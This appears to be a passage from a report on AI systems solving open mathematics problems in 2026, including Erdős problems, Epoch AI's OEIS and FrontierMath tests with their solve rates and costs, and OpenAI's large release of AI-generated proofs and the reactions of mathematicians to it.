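A common objection to these results is that AI solved problems nobody had seriously tried. Much of the record supports this. Bloom says that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and forgotten until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Feng and colleagues concluded that the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions Aletheia answered. *From Solvers to Research* counts roughly 120 AI contributions that involved no significant human help. For about half of these, comparable literature was known beforehand or found later.

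The "open" label is weak evidence of past effort, so prizes, earlier papers and partial results are better guides. By these measures, #90 was not an easy problem. Erdős returned to it many times and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. On 16 April 2026, Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. OpenAI announced the disproof about a month later.

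AI has also solved #146 and #183. Problem #146 concerns how many edges a graph can have without containing a given graph of a certain sparse kind. In #183, every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of *k* colors. With two colors, six points are enough to force a triangle whose sides all have the same color, and with three colors, 17 points are enough. The problem is to determine how fast the minimum number of points needed grows as *k* increases. Adamczewski and Bloom describe #90, #146 and #183 as famous problems on which mathematicians had written numerous papers, and so call AI's solution of them a "watershed moment" for its ability to do meaningful research.

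A more careful version of the objection is that #90 was easier than its history suggests. Erdős believed the conjecture, so most people who worked on it probably tried to prove it. Bloom explains in his remarks with Alon and colleagues that to disprove it, someone had to spend serious time trying, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to finish the argument. Few people were likely to meet all three conditions.

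Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at the Collège de France, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For #90, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and a later one might be to try number fields of increasing degree. He suspects the full set is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a longer one. He would still have recommended the #90 paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. He also expects AI to produce many solutions that will be harder to discount.

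This version of the objection is plausible, but it doesn't make the headroom smaller. If experts missed a short route to one of the best-known problems in combinatorics for 80 years, they have probably missed others on less-studied problems. There have also been successes beyond these three problems. OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included solutions to three Erdős problems. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 difficult conjectures in Bloom's test set, according to Epoch AI (2026).

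The claim that AI solved only easy problems was therefore fair for this list in January 2026 but wrong by the end of May. The list is much weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics. Most of its problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been more accessible to language models than other areas. Past human effort will also become a less useful guide to the difficulty of the remaining problems. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them now that AI can.

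## Solve rates on fixed sets of obscure and important conjectures

Google DeepMind reported the failures in its two sweeps of Erdős problems, but each sweep tested a single system. In August and September 2026, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI released two tests that run several models on the same conjectures under the same budget. One uses obscure conjectures about integer sequences, and the other, which he built with Bloom, uses some of the most important Erdős problems that were still open. A third Epoch AI project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, collects unsolved problems whose answers a program can check.

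### Obscure conjectures about integer sequences

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public database where anyone can propose sequences and conjectures about them. Tsoukalas and colleagues collected 2,649 of its open conjectures and prompted Google's Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then wrote these in Lean. Eight were removed for technical reasons, and the other 492 make up *OEIS Open*.

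Aspen Meissner proposed one of the conjectures in 2025. It concerns the remainders when 1², 2², …, *n*² are divided by *n*. For *n* = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. Meissner conjectured that the total never exceeds (*n*² − 1)/2, rounded down, which is 12 for *n* = 5. A model proved this for $86, using fairly advanced number theory. A model disproved another conjecture, by Zhi-Wei Sun, for $56 by finding a large counterexample, *n* = 550,172.

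A model gets credit for a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is as good a task as a true one. The basic agent gives the model a command line, a text editor, a tool that reports how much of its budget is left, and standard mathematical software, but no internet access.

With one attempt and up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 (30%), GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. AlphaProof Nexus had solved 44 (9%) with a far more elaborate search, at a similar cost per solution. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaProof Nexus, because its language model was two to three months older than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Adamczewski also gave the models up to $200 per conjecture on a random subset of 100. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43.

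Giving the agent an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference on this subset. Neither did using a more complex agent that could delegate work to subagents, store notes and keep a to-do list. Perhaps the papers did not help because few of them discuss these conjectures. For 47% of the conjectures, the OEIS entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Sun alone proposed 37% of the conjectures, and other mathematicians have probably not seriously tried to solve most of them.

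Some of the solutions don't settle the original conjectures, because nobody checked all the Lean statements against the originals. After Adamczewski announced the results of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) to a mailing list of OEIS enthusiasts, readers soon found misformalizations. In one case, the formal statement confused two sequences. In another, a model disproved a conjecture about all positive *n* by taking *n* = 0. Another conjecture was that an OEIS sequence matches one in a figure in a published paper, but the Lean version defined the figure's sequence as a copy of the OEIS sequence, so the two matched automatically.

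Adamczewski recommends being sceptical of any solution that cost less than $5. He gives costs for solutions to 153 conjectures, and at least 68 of those solutions cost less than that. If all 68 conjectures were misformalized, the remaining 85 would still be 17% of the set. The true solve rate is probably much closer to 30%, because many cheap solutions are correct proofs of easy conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review the 44 conjectures that their system solved, and found no misformalizations.

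### What higher solve rates would cost

Claude Opus 4.8's solutions cost an average of $10 each, excluding failed attempts. If each of the 345 failures used its full $50 budget, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution.

The solve rate rises by about ten percentage points each time spending per conjecture increases tenfold. Starting from 44% at $200, this gives

solve rate (%) = 44 + 10 × log₁₀(limit ÷ $200).

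By this formula, the model would solve 54% of the conjectures with a limit of $2,000 each, and 64% with a limit of $20,000. Each extra solution costs more than the limit, because the model also spends more on the conjectures it still fails to solve. For every 100 conjectures, raising the limit from $200 to $2,000 adds ten solutions, but it also adds $1,800 to the cost of each of the 46 remaining failures.

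| Solve rate | Limit per conjecture | Average cost of each extra solution |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | $200 | |
| 54% | $2,000 | About $8,900 |
| 64% | $20,000 | About $71,000 |

These are extrapolations, since no run went beyond $200, and they apply only to a fixed model. The rise from 30% at $50 to 44% at $200 involved a newer model as well as a larger budget. At this slope, the fourfold increase in spending alone should add only about six points.

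There are several reasons to expect the line to bend. A straight line on this scale means that about as many conjectures cost between $20 and $200 to solve as between $200 and $2,000, and that pattern may not continue. It must end by about $80 million per conjecture, where the formula reaches 100%. Some conjectures may have no proof or disproof, and others may be as hard as famous open problems. For $4, one model proved that a conjecture of Sun's would imply Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. A few thousand dollars is therefore unlikely to be enough to prove Sun's conjecture.

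Time could also become a constraint, because the agents had to stop after 72 hours of work. And the models knew their budgets, so a model with $2,000 might, for example, try more ambitious approaches from the start than one with $200, which could make the line steeper. Better models are a more likely source of improvement, since they can raise the whole line without more spending.

### Important conjectures: FrontierMath Erdős

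For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom looked for problems whose solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no upper limit on difficulty. His choices reflect his own tastes as well as Erdős's, and seven of them are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. The 68 conjectures come from 65 problems. One problem asks how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the set includes a separate conjecture for each.

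Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. GPT-6 Astra's other attempts could exceed the $300 limit because Adamczewski and Bloom had to guess the unreleased model's price, and they guessed about half the true figure. The model failed on 65 of the conjectures at a cost of around $550 each.

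With so few successes, the score is imprecise. If the conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true solve rate would be 0.4% to about 10%. A model with a true rate of 3% would score zero about one time in eight. But GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other models is probably real, because it solved the same two problems in ten attempts out of ten when Adamczewski and Bloom repeated the test.

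Further attempts with larger budgets and different agents raised the total solved to five of the 68. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Each of the two new proofs came in only one of three attempts, so repeating an attempt can help. But GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts in total on 56 of the unsolved conjectures and never succeeded.

The oldest of the five problems, #1, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of 2 have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is one less than the 8 in {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set with *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2*ⁿ*. GPT-6 Astra proved that it need not be, because the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2*ⁿ* as one likes. The smallest fraction any earlier construction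 had reached was about 0.22.

Problem #548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962 that every graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points. A tree is a connected graph with no cycles. For *k* = 3, the conjecture means that if a graph has more than *n*/2 edges, two of them must share a point. The general case had been open for over 60 years, although mathematicians had proved many special cases.

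GPT-6 Astra's proof is surprisingly short. For every possible ordering of the *n* points, it counts the points that share an edge with the first point. If the graph has *m* edges, these counts add up to 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if some tree with *k* points is missing from the graph, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, so a graph with more edges than this contains every tree with *k* points.

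The other solutions were a disproof of #74, about infinite graphs that are nearly two-colorable, and proofs of #126 and #571. Problem #126 is about how many different primes must divide the sums when *n* whole numbers are added in pairs. In 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes is at least of order log *n*. GPT-6 Astra improved this to the square root of *n*, and found two weaker proofs by different arguments. Problem #571 is about how many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph. Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five.

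More solutions soon came from outside the test. By 29 October, people or AI had solved 17 of the problems, and many of those solutions were in a large release of proofs that OpenAI published that month, according to Epoch AI. Solvers outside the test did not have to follow the one-attempt rule or the $300 limit, so the 25% solved by then does not show what a newer model would score. The change was still rapid, since Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber by August.

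### Why the two scores are so far apart

Three models took both tests, and their scores fell to zero on the important problems even though they had more money to spend.

| Model | OEIS Open | FrontierMath Erdős, $300 limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% of 492, $50 limit | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% of 100, $200 limit | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% of 100, $200 limit | 0% |

The models in the table are the same, so they can't explain the gap. The agents differed, since the Erdős test used the more complex agent and the collection of papers, but neither had mattered for the OEIS conjectures. The Lean statements are a more plausible factor. Some of the OEIS scores come from misformalized conjectures, whereas volunteers had written most of the Erdős statements and Bloom reviewed the new ones.

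Formalization probably accounts for more of the gap, because proofs of important conjectures are more likely to rely on theorems that Mathlib lacks. In an extreme case, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the people formalizing it had to derive one deep result from scratch. A model that found this argument during the Erdős test would almost certainly have run out of money before submitting it.

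GPT-6 Astra may therefore be able to find correct arguments for a much larger share of these problems than the 3% it scored. The solved problems are consistent with this. The model solved only #74 and #126 within the official budget, and Bloom describes both solutions as elementary.

Even so, Bloom's problems are surely much harder. Gemini had selected conjectures that suited automated proof and had avoided famous ones. Most of Bloom's problems had survived decades of work by mathematicians, who would have solved the easier ones already. Because Bloom selected for both importance and difficulty, the tests cannot separate their effects. An important question that nobody has worked on might be no harder than a typical OEIS conjecture.

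Solve rates also seem to depend more on whether the problems are open than on a benchmark's reputed difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Those problems can take researchers days, but they have known answers and require no proof.

### Unsolved problems with a verifier

FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids formalization by requiring an object instead of a proof. Each problem has a verifier, which may just check a solution to an equation or may run specialized mathematical software. The object must be feasible to check but impractical to find by brute-force search. Bloom, Litt and Romik make up the editorial board.

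The problems fall into four tiers of notability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* defines a "Moderately Interesting" problem as one at least ten years old that at least two independent teams have worked on. A "Solid Result" is what a strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce as a typical paper. A "Major Advance" would attract attention across a broad area such as number theory, and a "Breakthrough" would interest the typical mathematician in any area. When the board was unsure, it chose the lower tier.

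Epoch AI runs new models four times on each problem, with web access and up to a million tokens of output per run. It doesn't publish a percentage for each model, because it retires a problem once someone has solved it. The headline figure is the number of problems that AI has solved, regardless of who ran the model or how much it cost, so it measures progress on a fixed list rather than a solve rate at a stated budget.

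When the list grew to 50 problems on 31 July 2026, AI had solved three, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Hadamard matrix of order 668 raised the count to at least four in August, or 8% of the list, if joint solutions by people and AI are included.

The count also depends on which problems stay on the list. The first one AI solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Barreto and Price with getting the solution, and reports that Brian had tried the problem several times and planned to publish the result. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. It had removed another AI-solved problem in March for a similar reason. Both decisions may be correct, but they lower the count. A problem may also look less notable once a machine has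 solved it.

HorizonMath is another set of unsolved problems, with 101 in total. Some ask for a construction or an improvement on a known record. Others ask for a closed form, an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can compute only approximately. For example, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 1.645, and its closed form is π²/6. HorizonMath accepts a formula that matches the number to high precision, and uses a language model to reject answers that simply copy the digits. A match is strong evidence but not a proof, and HorizonMath describes the accepted formulas as conjectures. The main advantage of Adamczewski's two tests is that a Lean proof leaves no such doubt.

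### Who solved it: a Hadamard matrix and the group M₂₃

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their columns. This is one of order 4:

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

Apart from orders 1 and 2, only multiples of 4 are possible, and mathematicians have long conjectured that every multiple of 4 occurs. The smallest order with no known example was 668. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill a grid of that size, far too many to try, but a laptop can check a proposed grid in seconds by comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows.

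In August 2026, Alpöge posted such a grid on social media, along with others for every missing order up to 2,000. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that Alpöge called the work "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude. Some mathematicians were annoyed that the result amounted to a single post, though Nechita liked it. The conjecture about all multiples of 4 is still open.

On 12 August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, in case the three people turned out to have contributed significantly to the main ideas. The day before, it had marked the Mathieu group M₂₃ problem as solved by humans, although that work had also involved AI.

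The M₂₃ problem concerns the symmetries of polynomials. The three roots of *z*³ − 2 can be rearranged in six ways, and all six preserve every algebraic relation with rational coefficients that holds between the roots. For *z*³ − 3*z* + 1, only three of the six do. The rearrangements that preserve all the relations form the polynomial's Galois group. The inverse Galois problem is to determine whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients.

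M₂₃ consists of 10,200,960 of the roughly 2.6 × 10²² rearrangements of 23 objects. It is one of the 26 sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to none of the infinite families. *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q* (Jackson, 2026) reports that mathematicians proved the result for the other 25 between 1984 and 1989, but that every attempt on M₂₃ failed for nearly four decades. The blog post *Third SAIR competition* notes that M₂₃ was also the only unresolved case among all groups that can arise from irreducible polynomials of degree up to 23. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* puts the problem in the "Major Advance" tier.

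In *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, Huang, Jackson and colleagues give an explicit polynomial of degree 23. One of them said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Another said people had clearly made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI credited AI only if the main ideas were unambiguously the AI's, so it credited the humans.

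On 16 September, it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but not autonomous. By then it had seen several problems that people solved by actively directing AI, and that would probably have remained unsolved otherwise. The M₂₃ solution seems to fit this description fairly well. It suggests counting such cases as AI solutions when an analysis needs a yes-or-no answer. Under the old rule, the count of AI solutions covered only autonomous work. Under the suggested reading, it also includes work that still needs a skilled mathematician, which an AI company could not reproduce just by buying more computing.

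### Constructions and missing answers

The list leaves out most research questions because a verifier can check an example but usually can't check a claim that none exists. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom suggests that AI may be unusually good at the questions the list includes.

This would be less of a problem if AI could solve little besides constructions, but recent evidence suggests it can solve more. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21%) are counterexamples. Three of GPT-6 Astra's five Erdős solutions are also proofs of general statements. This evidence goes against Romik's expectation in the summer that for at least a year AI's breakthroughs would be fairly short proofs, mostly of counterexamples or rare objects.

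Some problems on the list probably have no solution of the required form, because the object either does not exist or is too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI combined rough guesses for each problem and concluded that the share of such problems is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%. It left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution, but kept some on which they disagree. One of these requires a counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, according to which any space that can be continuously deformed into a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as the sphere for the purposes of calculus.

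On these estimates, between 30 and 45 of the 50 problems are solvable, so four solutions would be 9% to 13% of the solvable ones. If progress stops at 35 solutions, nobody will know whether AI has reached its limit or run out of solvable problems. Adamczewski's tests mostly avoid this difficulty because a model can also earn credit by proving that an object doesn't exist.

### What the tests imply about headroom

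Together, the tests suggest plenty of headroom in solving many obscure conjectures and much less, at current prices, in solving important ones. A solved OEIS conjecture cost about $127 including failures, while a solved problem in the official Erdős run cost about $10,000, or 80 times as much. If the 30% solve rate held for all 2,649 conjectures in the original OEIS corpus, one attempt at each would solve about 800 for roughly $100,000. The true number is probably lower because Gemini selected promising candidates for the test. Low demand for the answers limits this kind of work more than money does.

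For important problems, $10,000 is also small compared with the salary of a mathematician who might work on one for years. But there are far fewer important problems than obscure ones. Bloom judged that about a tenth of the open Erdős problems met his standard, and people and AI solved a quarter of those within two months. The list was not meant to be complete, and the 51 remaining problems are presumably harder on average. Still, a large company could plausibly solve most of the accessible problems on a list like this in a few rounds. Further headroom in depth would then depend on better models or new important questions.

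It would also depend on whether AI can develop new theory, meaning a new body of concepts and methods. Bloom hoped that many of the problems with verifiers would require this, and expected most solutions to his Erdős problems to contain important new ideas. None of the solutions that mathematicians have described so far is a clear case of new theory. The disproof of #74 and the proofs of #126 use elementary methods, and the Erdős–Sós proof is a counting argument. GPT-6 Astra disproved #1 with linear algebra, and Bloom found the argument more natural when he rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. The M₂₃ polynomial came from computing Belyi maps, a type of function that number theorists already used to study Galois groups.

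The proof of #571 might be an exception. Bloom says it will take time to understand how it relates to the large body of earlier work on the problem. The Hadamard matrix is even harder to judge, because a grid of signs can be correct without showing how someone found it. Litt expects this difficulty with record-breaking problems in general, where we may learn only afterward whether a model did something new or scaled up an existing method.

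The tests are also poorly suited to finding new theory. A model that invented a theory during the Erdős test would have to define it in Lean, prove its basic results and apply it for $300. A verifier gives no credit for theory. The lack of examples is therefore only weak evidence that AI can't produce new theory.

Known methods also turned out to be able to prove more than specialists had thought. Mathematicians worked on the Erdős–Sós conjecture for more than 60 years, and its proof was a short count of orderings. Before September 2026, few people would have guessed that it had a proof like this, and nobody knows how many other important conjectures do.

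## OpenAI's attempt on about 4,000 open problems

Epoch AI's two Lean tests covered 560 conjectures in total. OpenAI has tried several times as many, although its first large announcement did not indicate this. On 1 August 2026, the company published ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, nobody had made progress on any of the ten main questions for at least a decade. The results span high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, operator algebras, extremal combinatorics and several parts of theoretical computer science. Some are improvements rather than complete solutions. In the text reposted by Human Progress, OpenAI wrote that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" an open problem.

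One of the ten settles Ehrhart's volume conjecture. In two dimensions, the conjecture concerns convex shapes whose center of mass is the only point inside them with whole-number coordinates. The area of such a shape is at most 4.5, which a right triangle with two sides of length 3 achieves. The model determined the corresponding maximum volume in every dimension.

OpenAI said finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each. That figure leaves out failed attempts, and OpenAI did not say how many there were. In *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), repeated a rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a solve rate of 2%. If each failure also cost $200, each solution would have cost $10,000, about the same as in GPT-6 Astra's official run on Bloom's Erdős problems. A commenter on the blog had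 heard that OpenAI was holding back other results. If so, the true solve rate was higher.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI reported in its 21 September statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that a new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem. The company had begun training the model on 28 August.

A much larger release followed two weeks later. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and was publishing 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, roughly one group per problem. OpenAI described the results as resolving open problems or making substantial progress on them. Almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes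 Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. The best-known result, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the strip where they could lie, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

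When the model gets only one prompt, a mathematician can't steer it while it works, but the prompt itself can contain a mathematical idea. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't confirm that the others were autonomous, though they may well have been.

### Three ways to count the solve rate

The solve rate of 9.3% (372 of about 4,000 problems) counts partial progress as success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. A special case might be a proof for even numbers when the conjecture is about all numbers.

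| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any released result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Any result with a complete Lean proof | About 156, and at most 300 | 3.9%, and at most 7.5% |

The last row is uncertain because OpenAI counts Lean proofs by manuscript, and problems with manuscripts have almost two each on average. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the underlying count as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. If 42% of the problems with manuscripts have a Lean proof, the number of such problems is 156. If each of the 300 formalized manuscripts belongs to a different problem, the number is 300. Some of these proofs cover only special cases, so fewer problems have a full, computer-checked solution. That number would be about 100, or 2.5% of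 the 4,000, if full and partial results were equally likely to have a Lean proof.

Failed attempts also add to the cost per solution. If each attempt cost between $100 and $1,000, all 4,000 together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or between $1,700 and $17,000 per full solution. Failed attempts may have run longer than successful ones, which would raise these figures.

According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a solve rate of 45%. The most likely reason for the drop is that OpenAI picked promising problems first and had to be less selective to reach 4,000. If the 45% refers to the 100 or so solutions that OpenAI had in September, the model had tried about 220 problems by then. The other 3,800 or so would have produced about 270 results, a rate of 7%. OpenAI may also have spent more on each problem at first, or counted successes differently.

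### How hard the 4,000 problems were

How OpenAI selected the problems matters as much as how many it attempted. Henry Wilton, a mathematician who works on infinite groups, complained two days after the release that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. His comment is in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses. The total of about 4,000 gives an overall failure rate, but it doesn't show whether the unsolved problems were harder than the solved ones.

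Leech and colleagues call the 4,000 "major open problems", but many of them probably aren't major, since the set is a third as large as the whole OpenFrontiers corpus, which includes duplicates and minor questions. But the release also has apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems ranked as most important. Even if the model attempted all 500, it succeeded on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the rest.

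This is surprising because models did far worse on important conjectures than on obscure ones in Epoch AI's tests. One possible explanation is that OpenAI released its important results and left out minor ones. Another is that the AI systems that produced the ranking placed problems higher if they suit AI. Importance may also have little to do with difficulty for this model. Bloom's test can't rule that out because he selected for both importance and difficulty.

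### Fields the release covers

Most of the large runs before October used Erdős's problems or integer sequences, so they focused on number theory and combinatorics. Leech and colleagues say the new results cover most broad areas of mathematics.

| Field | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | Can an algorithm always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions? | No |
| Group theory | Is Thompson's group *F* amenable, meaning that it allows a fair way of averaging over its elements? | No |
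| Group theory | If an algorithm can tell which products in a finitely generated group are equal, does the group sit inside a simple group with a finite description? (Boone–Higman conjecture) | Yes |
| Topology | Do the loops in a four-dimensional closed aspherical space determine its shape? (Borel conjecture) | Not always |
| Computer science | Can a Fourier transform take fewer than about *n* log *n* steps? | Yes, barely |

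The group theorist Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the release had solved almost all the major open problems in his field, though the Whitehead conjecture remained open. He had tried many times to solve the question about Thompson's group with ChatGPT and failed. The OpenFrontiers count included very few group theory problems because the field's main list was missing, so the number of listed problems in a field did not reliably indicate what AI could do there.

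The release is also broad in the kinds of result it contains, since only 21% are counterexamples.

### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that would determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. By 1970 mathematicians had proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation. They could not answer the same question for rational numbers, or fractions. The two questions differ because an equation such as 2*x* = 1 can have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers. The equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has both a whole-number solution, *x* = 3, *y* = 5, and a fractional one, *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000.

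A computer can try all the fractions in turn, so it will eventually find a solution to an equation if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends. OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can always recognize when an equation has no solution.

The obvious strategy was to build on the 1970 theorem by finding an equation containing *x* and some extra unknowns that has a solution in fractions exactly when *x* is a whole number. Attaching a copy of this equation to each unknown would turn any question about whole numbers into a question about fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which the 1970 theorem rules out. Equations like this exist for some other properties. For example, a fraction *x* is at least 0 exactly when *x* = *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² for some fractions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. But nobody has found such an equation for being a whole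 number, and the model's proof does not use one.

The proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other new theorems from the release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed, and a mistake in either would leave a gap in this proof too. The dependence also shows that the model's results can build on one another, much as theorems do in a research program.

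### A slightly faster Fourier transform

A Fourier transform converts *n* measurements, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of *n* frequencies. Each strength depends on all the measurements, so calculating them one at a time takes about *n*² steps. The standard fast method splits the measurements into two halves, transforms each half and combines the results in about *n* more steps. It splits each half the same way until only single measurements remain, which takes log₂ *n* rounds, so the total is about *n* log₂ *n* steps. For a million measurements, this reduces the work from about a trillion steps to about 20 million.

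For decades nobody knew whether a faster method existed. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as *n* times a power of log *n*, with an exponent of 0.9999999999999 instead of 1. Even with no extra overhead, it saves less than one step in a billion for a million measurements.

Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects no practical use for the Fourier result soon and knows of no direct application for any of the October results. He still considers them valuable, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 could use them for other purposes, some of them practical. The Fourier result shows why this is plausible, since it removes a barrier that people suspected was absolute, and later methods may bring larger improvements.

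### Corrections and withdrawals

According to Signal Desk, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts by 8 October and removed three because of a sign error. Some reports therefore count 719 manuscripts instead of 722. Two days later, Leech and colleagues counted 14 repairs besides the three withdrawals, and called this normal for mathematics at the research frontier.

These 17 cases are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true share with errors is probably higher because specialists had had only four days to read them. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Wilton expected it to take months to check and digest the proofs he cared about, and found that the quality of the writing varied wildly.

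The Lean proofs don't have gaps of this kind, but people still need to compare their statements with the original problems. Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the match. In the audit of Formal Conjectures, three of 100 statements were weaker than intended. At that rate, about nine of the 300 formalized results would prove less than they appear to. OpenAI's rate could be higher or lower, since it wrote its statements by a different process.

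### How specialists judged the results

Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal. They wonder whether the release made 6 October the biggest day in the history of mathematics or, in a phrase from a post by Litt, only "the most significant measure" of a technology's impact over a decade. They also quote Calegari, who called the zeta function result a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

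Roman Sauer gives the most detailed testimony on originality in Proofs and Prompts. His favorite technique replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat close up, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. The model used this technique and two papers based on it to solve two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative". They are a particularly clear example of what Bloom expected AI to be good at, connecting pieces of mathematics that specialists had kept separate. Because the technique was Sauer's, the solutions are evidence that the model can use existing theory creatively, but not that it can develop new theory.

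Not everyone accepted that the problems were important. Wu noticed that some people were still playing down the problems solved in their own fields, although he no longer found this convincing in his. Wilton said he cared a lot about at least 13 of the problems on the list. He objected that mathematicians had built up open problems over decades or centuries as a resource to give their work structure and long-term goals, and that a single release had used up much of that resource in his field.

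New papers supply about 420 conjectures a month, more than the whole October release settled. His argument matters for headroom because very few of them will become goals that a field organizes itself around for decades, and mathematicians usually need years to recognize such goals. Nicholas Williams pointed out in the same collection that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. In group theory, the need for good conjectures may soon limit how much important work is left for AI.

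### What the advisory group asked OpenAI to disclose

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, consists of nine mathematicians and physicists, including Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they decided to form an independent group instead. Hairer writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members receive no payment and have signed nothing that restricts their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements.

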